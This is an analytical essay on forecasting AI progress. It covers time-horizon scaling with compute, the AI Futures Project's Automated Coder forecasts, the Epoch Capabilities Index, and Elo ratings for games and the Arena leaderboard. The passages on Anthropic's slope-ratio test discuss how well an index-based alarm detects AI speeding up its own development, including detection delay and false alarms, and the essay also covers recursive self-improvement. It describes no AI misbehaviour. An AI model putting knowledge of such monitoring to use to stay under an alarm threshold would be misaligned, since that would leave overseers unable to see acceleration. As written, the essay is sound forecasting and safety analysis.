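Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on models that share algorithms but differ in training compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. If the law holds, each family's horizons should lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and the line should be equally steep for every family. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

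The fit used one shared slope for 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). But the points levelled off at the top, so the largest models had shorter horizons than the line predicted.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The ratio of training text to model size therefore differed between sizes, but it probably varied less across the models METR tested. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same error in predicting text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

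The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the evidence comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Some levelling off remained after the adjustment, and a curve that allowed for it fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The fit also doesn't test the second equation, because it could be perfect even if algorithms improved for reasons unrelated to experimental compute.

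### Delays from a compute slowdown

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings. They took OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. On these projections, research compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

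A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the plain trend implies. The delay is longer because 80% horizons start shorter, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years.

For the same reason, a slowdown lengthens lead times as well as postponing dates. In this forecast, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by two years and a one-month horizon by four years. The step from one week to one month would take about 14 months at the seven-month doubling time, but it takes a little over three years with the slowdown.

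The delays grow if the returns to compute diminish, and the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is some evidence that they do. With the curved version of F, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

### Progress without AI researchers

The second equation leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. In their model, a million automated researchers would make no difference unless they also had more chips for experiments.

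An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. With estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding human staff therefore changes the result only slightly. But the same estimates give labour two thirds of the weight in research, so the result could change a great deal if AI systems began to do researchers' work and their number grew much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

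Horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. The table shows when GPT-5's original horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours) at two constant doubling times, alongside the slowdown forecast. It assumes that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

| Assumption | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | March 2029 | August 2030 |
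| Doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November 2026 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| Slowdown forecast | 2033 | Seven years later than the plain trend |

Other forecasters made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would have required a doubling every 96 days, which seemed much too fast. Recent growth, with a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), would miss that date by only a few months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 had also been too low.

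The fast growth is consistent with the claim about slowdowns, because OpenAI projected that compute growth wouldn't slow until about 2028. But it casts doubt on the exchange rate between effective compute and time horizons. At γ = 0.454, horizons can double every 3.6 months only if effective compute grows about 160-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms have to improve about 36-fold a year, which is at the top of the range that Whitfill and colleagues consider plausible. Either algorithms have been improving that fast, or developers have found ways to get longer horizons from the same effective compute, such as training models specifically on long tasks.

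*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is roughly right, the compute-only equation already omits a large contribution from AI itself, and the 2033 date is probably too late even if spending slows as projected.

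### The horizon at which coding is automated

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, builds this feedback into its model. It published the first version alongside *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI development, and replaced it that December with the model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

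To convert horizons into a date, the model first estimates how effective compute would have grown with only human researchers, which turns METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. It extends that trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs, to find the effective compute required. A separate simulation estimates when a company will have that much, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI along the way.

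The forecaster has to supply the required horizon, and the group's members disagree about it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder needed an 80% horizon of three years of work, and Lifland thought 125 years. These figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or 19 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo has since lowered his figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, or 25 months at the same rate.

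A requirement of 125 years for a single task is within the range of labour that large software projects can use, since a hundred engineers working for fifteen months put in that much between them. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed the disagreement partly to how each of them counts work that many people do in parallel, and partly to how reliable they think an Automated Coder must be.

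The kind of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon more like hours or days. An AI could therefore pass a one-year horizon on these tasks while a company still needed its engineers for everything else.

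Disagreement about the required horizon changes the model's forecast less than the number of doublings suggests. Lifland started from Kokotajlo's settings, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and raised the required horizon from one year to 125 years. This delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The increase is about seven doublings, which would have taken 31 months at a constant doubling time.

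### Doublings that get easier

The delay is shorter mainly because the model assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so they conclude that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

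If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months.

As n grows without limit, this approaches d / (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from an invented 80% horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months. It applies r directly to calendar time, while the real model applies it to effective compute.

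| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | To a 1-year horizon | To a 125-year horizon | Difference | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44 months | 72 months | 28 months | never |
| 95% | 34 months | 48 months | 14 months | 80 months |
| 90% | 27 months | 34 months | 7 months | 40 months |

The faster the doublings shorten, the less it matters which horizon the forecaster requires. But the forecast then depends heavily on r, which is hard to estimate from only a few years of data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The plain exponential gave 2030 with the faster four-month doubling time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that this parameter alone could move its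 forecast from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's main objection is that nobody has defined time horizons of such lengths well enough to estimate the parameter. A "three-year horizon" might mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with less. He also thinks that a horizon of three years, let alone 125, is far more than an AI needs before coding stops being the main bottleneck in AI research. Kokotajlo agrees that 125 years is more than it needs.

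The argument from infinity also shows only that the trend must bend eventually. The trend could stay exponential up to a horizon of a year and then jump when developers find a new method. The group answers that a forecaster who doesn't know when the jump will come should spread the probability of a jump over many dates, which makes the average forecast bend smoothly. That is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it gives no reason to expect an early bend.

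The recent acceleration in time horizons isn't good evidence that they are heading for infinity. Kokotajlo pointed out that scores on other benchmarks also sped up around 2024, although the argument that horizons will become infinite doesn't apply to those scores. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace. He also worried that by 2027 METR would have mostly stopped measuring horizons, because long tasks cost so much to build and to time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell a horizon heading for infinity from one still doubling steadily.

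### Replacing the horizon

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons altogether. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and converts effective compute directly into the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / effective compute)^v),

where E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks and v sets how steeply the share rises. People work only on the remaining tasks, so once AI can do half of them, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032, even though Kwa assumes no accelerating horizons and never lets AI do quite everything.

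This avoids the argument about 125-year tasks, but v is also uncertain. Over Kwa's range of values, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between three and more than eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. At his starting growth rates, which multiply to 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if automation didn't speed up research. So if the warning point is half-automated research and the danger point is nearly complete automation, the lead time remains very uncertain.

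By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to share some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of their horizon method: it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend accelerates. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and they assume that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially.

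Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months, so the choice of endpoint affects this forecast much less than it affected those based on horizons.

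The starting point is less reliable, though, because people can't easily tell how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study whose results METR considered too low. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 implies 44 months to an Automated Coder, and an uplift of 4 implies 13 months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also objected that even a huge speed-up of human engineers doesn't show that AI could work without them.

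The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the parameters. The forecasters tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift parameters.

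The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. On November 10, all the forecasters behind the latest update expected AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, a more advanced milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Forecasters can use that estimate without deciding how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do.

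## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its use as an alarm for acceleration

Anthropic also checks its models' test scores for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. No single benchmark can show such a change for long, because models soon come close to a perfect score. GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, but only 1% of those in a mock version of the AIME, an American maths competition. GPT-5 solved 87% of the mock AIME. GSM8K could therefore measure almost no progress after GPT-4, and the mock AIME could measure very little before it. Epoch AI, which collected these scores, finds that models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years. A benchmark that gave a warning three years ahead could therefore be saturated before those three years were over.

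The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

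The left side is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. It turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score, which is 50% when the two are equal. The slope a_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

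| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level more sharply, but models also exhaust it sooner.

Models that have taken several tests make it possible to place those tests on one scale. In an invented example where every slope is 1, model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. Neither took the other's test, but model C took both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. That puts C one unit above A and one unit below B, so B is two units above A.

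With real data, a program searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so the method did not assume the steady rise over time that they found. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

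### Which parts of the scale are convention

The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

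The shape of the S-curve can affect a lead time, although neither of those choices does. The logistic curve treats an improvement from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to one from 50% to 73%. Lewis, who also doubted that hours of work measure ability, points out that other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. He considers this a minor problem by itself, because the broad pattern would stay the same.

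Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. Progress toward a danger point could be one of them.

### From index points to hours of work

To give the numbers a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both figures, and checked it on the rest. The result was

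horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's measurements. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both figures.

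The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, so the doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months.

The paper's main text gives about five months, which fits the low end of the interval, but a footnote gives about four.

By the same formula, one doubling of the time horizon takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 index points. This agrees with Epoch's statement that 5 points roughly matched one doubling when it launched the index. The horizon is therefore roughly proportional to 2^(index/5). The invented scales Y and X at the beginning have the same kind of relationship, with 10 in place of 5. The next table starts from GPT-5 and assumes that the index rises by 14 points a year.

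| Years after GPT-5 | Index | Gain in the year | Time horizon | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | – | 2.3 hours | – |
| 1 | 164 | 14 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 2 | 178 | 14 | 111 hours | 95 hours |
| 3 | 192 | 14 | 771 hours | 660 hours |

The values in the index column rise linearly and those in the horizon column rise exponentially, but both describe the same progress. If the chart of horizons looks alarming and the chart of the index looks reassuring, the difference comes from the choice of axis.

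The conversion also needs care because a week can mean 40 working hours or 168 calendar hours. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which they translate into a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Their formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks, so the 17 weeks are probably closer to calendar weeks. A forecaster who took them for working weeks would misplace the danger point by about two doublings, or eight months.

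### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in index points

GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the index and GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher, which is 4.8 doublings at 5 points each. That gain took 29 months, an average of about 10 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

The last column of the table shows the time needed to gain 37 points, equivalent to the 7.4 doublings between a one-hour and a one-month horizon.

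| Rate | Points a year | Another GPT-4 to GPT-5 step | 37 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8 | 36 months | 56 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 9.9 | 29 months | 45 months |
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 20 months | 32 months |

The size of the step is uncertain. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, so at 14 points a year, another step of that size could take 17 to 25 months. Using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 4.3 points lower than the March version, would add almost four months to the estimate.

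The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 can also be expressed in effective compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in training compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units, or about 9 index points. At that rate, GPT-5 represents about 500 times the effective compute of GPT-4, though estimates from the individual families range from 190 to 6,300 times. Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress is also imprecise, with a central figure of about sixfold a year and a range from no progress to 50-fold.

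By autumn 2026 the frontier was about two thirds of another such step beyond GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now top the index. Neither met Epoch's standard for an employee in a recent trial (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

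Gaps between the leading models are small compared with the error in their scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate.

### The slope as an alarm

If AI began to speed up its own development, the line of best scores should bend upwards. Ho and colleagues tested how soon this could be detected with the index by simulating a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. They fitted two straight lines to the scores, one before and one after an automatically selected break, and raised an alarm if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise in the scores, the alarm came two or three months after the doubling.

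Detecting an acceleration in two or three months is quick compared with an annual review, but it would still use up some of the lead time. If 32 months remained and the pace of progress doubled, the time left would fall to 16 months, and detection could take nearly a fifth of that.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In simulations without acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real doubling occurred in one out of ten periods tested and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

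### Anthropic's version of the test

Anthropic adopted this approach in April 2026 in its *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models, mostly taken from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the two sets of data, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

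The company considers only those of its models that set a new high when they appeared. It picks a break in the sequence, fits a straight line to each side, and calculates

slope ratio = (points per year after the break) / (points per year before the break).

A ratio of 2 would match Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one, but the company also requires that the acceleration last and that AI cause it. Placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Progress had clearly sped up on this scale, but the size of the change depended heavily on where the break was placed, and a single new model accounted for much of it.

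Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration. It interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and found that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence but could not publish the details. Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own development, so any help must have come from weaker models. When staff work faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because testing ideas also takes compute. When Anthropic followed up early reports of major research contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind.

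These arguments are reasonable, but they mean the index alone can't trigger the threshold. The decision depends on interviews and internal records that outsiders can't check.

In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. By September it was comparing new models with the steeper trend since Mythos Preview. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), above the historical trend but roughly on the steeper one, and saw no sign of *further* acceleration. That is a fair reading, but if the steeper trend has held since April, it also suggests that the first acceleration has lasted. It was still unclear whether AI was responsible, and Anthropic's internal measures did not yet show a sustained twofold effect from AI. The index began rising faster in April, seven months before Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold,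 but this doesn't prove that AI caused the change.

### Why the test needs a linear scale

Changing the scale's unit or zero doesn't affect the slope ratio, because both slopes change by the same factor, but stretching only part of the scale can change it. In the table that starts from GPT-5, the index gains 14 points in each of the first two years, a ratio of 1. The horizon gains 14 hours in the first year and 95 in the second, a ratio of about 7. A slope test run on hours would therefore raise an alarm every year even if the index rose steadily.

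Smaller distortions matter too. If a point above 150 took half as much real improvement as a point below it, steady progress would produce a ratio of 2 as soon as models passed 150. If it took twice as much, a real doubling of the pace would not show up in the ratio. The scores alone are not enough to rule out either distortion, because the spacing of the scale depends on the S-curve and on which benchmarks are available at each level.

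Anthropic regards the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks it had were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have given the model a noticeably higher or lower score. Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting a benchmark in half changes the result, because the benchmark then gets twice the weight.

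Whether Mythos Preview counts as an acceleration depends on the index used. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's it appeared to represent about six months of progress in two, a threefold acceleration. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and long agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on maths at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's because he thinks coding and agentic skills matter more for AI that improves AI. That is a sensible reason to prefer it as an alarm, but other people can't rerun the test without Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

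### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues' slope test also detected a break in the historical data in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below their threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI reports an increase from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It considers this increase consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and notes that both accelerations roughly coincided with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

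Lewis suspects the two measures may share a distortion. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. In 2024, as developers turned to reasoning models, many new benchmarks appeared in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where such models are strongest. A scale that combines all available tests would then give more weight to the new models' strengths, and their scores would rise faster even if overall ability did not.

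In principle, the formula can separate better models from changed tests, because each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. But this works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, which Lewis doubts. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when he removed a setting that pulls all the slopes towards zero. If the second figure is right, the normal fit understates the new slopes by a quarter compared with the old ones, and so requires about a third more capability to explain the same improvement in scores. By a rough calculation, correcting this alone would reduce a 1.95-fold acceleration to about 1.5-fold.

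Lewis made the same argument about the switch from short to long tasks in METR's set. If he is right, the agreement between the index and the time horizons is weak evidence, because both switched to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

Epoch AI's supporting checks only partly answer the objection that the acceleration comes from mixing old and new tests. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a separate maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Lewis replies that all but one of the benchmarks in the maths index date from 2024 or later, so it could have the same fault. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and Lewis would expect its trend to be steady if mixing tests caused the acceleration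 in the other measures.

WeirdML has few early results, however. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's scores into time horizons and finds that they double about every five months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its figures imply a doubling time of six months up to Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and four and a half months after that. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the data are too imprecise to show whether there was a moderate acceleration.

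New benchmarks also can't explain all of the gains in 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark published in 2023, before any reasoning model existed. Reasoning training therefore brought a real and rapid gain on at least some fixed tests. Lewis's objection is stronger against the claim that *general* ability began to grow twice as fast, but he calls his own evidence far from conclusive.

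The dispute over the 2024 bend has little effect on a lead time measured between two points on the recent part of the scale, because the recent rate applies to both. It matters more for judging whether progress will speed up again. If the pace really doubled in 2024, it could double again, and a government that thinks it has 32 months should have a plan for 16. If the bend came largely from the tests, there is less evidence that such jumps happen.

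### Four scales instead of one

All these slope tests assume that one number describes a model's ability. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that requires interpreting images. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, two components explained most of the differences between scores. One was general capability, and the other, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and maths.

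Epoch now publishes separate indices for several fields, and the leading model can differ between them. GPT-6 Astra leads in maths with 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale of ability can fit both patterns. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch therefore rebuilt the index to give each test-taker four ability scores instead of one, and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions. The new version predicted scores held back from the fit much better than a single scale did.

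| Ability | Typical tests | Position of the best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science and maths questions | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and paid freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | Largely saturated benchmarks | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on them |

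The researchers caution that the science result has more to do with broad recall than with doing research.

On this version, the lead time depends on which ability a danger requires. If recent trends continue, the best models will take less than a year to go from the level of a skilled generalist to that of a committee of experts on agentic tasks, getting there by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they will reach the level of a single expert in spring 2027 and that of the best human performers only in mid-2028. A danger that requires both abilities could not arise until models had the slower one, and an average of the two would hide that delay.

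The extra detail makes the estimates less stable. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and without further assumptions, several different sets of abilities fitted those scores equally well. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks but had not yet reached the average person on puzzles.

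## Elo-style ratings: board games and the public chatbot leaderboard

Ratings based on contests between models don't saturate as single benchmarks do, because developers keep supplying stronger opponents. The usual method comes from chess, for which the physicist Arpad Elo designed a system in which the gap between two players' ratings fixes the odds of a game between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

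R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the games. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and A should win 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1.

The same gap in ratings therefore means the same odds anywhere on the scale. As on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the zero is arbitrary, so ratings from separate lists can't be compared. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1,507 points on the main list of the chatbot leaderboard Arena and 1,551 on its coding list. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, warns readers not to compare the two. It also describes the scores as a record of users' preferences, not a test of absolute ability.

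The Elo formula is also the simplest form of item response theory, with a test question in place of player B and a correct answer counted as a win. Only the unit differs, with one unit on the usual item response scale equal to about 174 Elo points. In Elo's system, 100 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against every opponent, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark its own slope, so the same gain in score changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks.

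### Chess from club player to champion

Computer chess shows how long it can take to gain such points. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, became the first to play in human tournaments and earned a rating of very roughly 1,450, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle reached master level in 1983, with about 2,250. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. The gain was about 1,350 points in 30 years, or 45 a year, though these figures are approximate because they mix American and international lists. At that pace, 100 points would take a little over two years and 400 points about nine.

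Suppose someone in 1983 had treated the first master-level program as the warning point and the world champion's level as the one to prepare for. At the 50 points a year that programs had gained since 1967, the remaining 550 points would have taken 11 years, but they took 14.

That is a respectable forecast, but it was easy to make for chess because the end point, the human champion's level, had a known rating on the same scale as the programs. The ratings also directly measured the ability in question, which was winning at chess.

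### Hex and the price of a point in compute

The chess record reflects both better programs and faster computers. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, isolated the effect of compute. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned entirely by self-play, using the AlphaZero method. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by matching them against each other in about 700 million games, 1,024 for each pair.

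Networks with very little training played no better than chance, and the best ones played perfectly. Between those extremes, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. A 400-point lead therefore required about 6.3 times as much compute, and a 100-point lead about 1.6 times.

Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games out of three. With ten times the compute, it wins ten out of eleven, a gap of 400 Elo points, so extra compute helped slightly more in Hex than it does in the toy game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

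If a Hex player's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, like that of recent AI models, its rating would rise by about 330 points a year. A 400-point gap would then take 15 months to cross instead of nine years.

Each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. Jones could predict performance on large boards from results on small ones, and he saw no sudden jumps, but he cautioned that this might be specific to Hex. He could also use perfect play as the natural zero of his rating scale, and few real activities have such a point.

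Even in this simple setting, training compute alone didn't determine a player's rating. A trained network could play better by searching through more possible moves before choosing one. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Conversation has no equivalent of perfect play in a board game, so chatbot ratings rely on people's judgment. The best-known ratings come from Arena (formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena), which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users submit a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer (Willison, 2025). LMSYS, the group that started Arena, ranked 13 models, including GPT-4, using 13,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). By November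 22, 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

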